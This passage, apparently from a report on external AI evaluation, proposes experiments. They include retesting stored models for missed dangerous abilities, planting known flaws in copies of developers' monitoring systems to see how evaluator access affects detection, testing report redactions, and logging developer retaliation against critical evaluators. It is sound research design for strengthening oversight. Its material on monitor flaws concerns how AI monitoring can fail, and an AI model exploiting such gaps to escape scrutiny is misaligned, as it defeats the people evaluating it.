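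A developer can store an old model and let evaluators test it again. If they retested it two years later with better methods, they might find dangerous abilities that earlier evaluators had missed. Correcting the earlier results would be somewhat like a company restating its accounts. The developer would also have to keep the old safeguards and records, since a model's risk depends on how the company used it.

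Researchers could test the effect of access directly by planting known flaws in copies of developers' monitoring systems. They would randomly assign evaluators either the limited access of the OpenAI pilots or the access of a senior employee, and give both groups the same time and computing resources. If evaluators found 40% of the flaws with limited access and 70% with fuller access, a trial with about 42 flaws in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more flaws if those at the same company were similar.

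Researchers could measure the effect of redactions by giving one panel of experts the public version of a report and another panel the full version. If both panels estimated about the same level of risk, the redactions would have removed little that readers needed to judge it. METR's assessment of Anthropic would be a good first report to test, if Anthropic allowed it.

The threat of losing access is harder to test by experiment. Developers and evaluators could instead keep a public record of every invitation, every refusal and every assessment that ended early. If evaluators consistently got less access after critical reports than after favourable ones on similar models, that would be strong evidence that developers were punishing criticism. The record would not show criticisms that evaluators left out to keep their access, so a separate team would also need to review some of their unpublished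 drafts.
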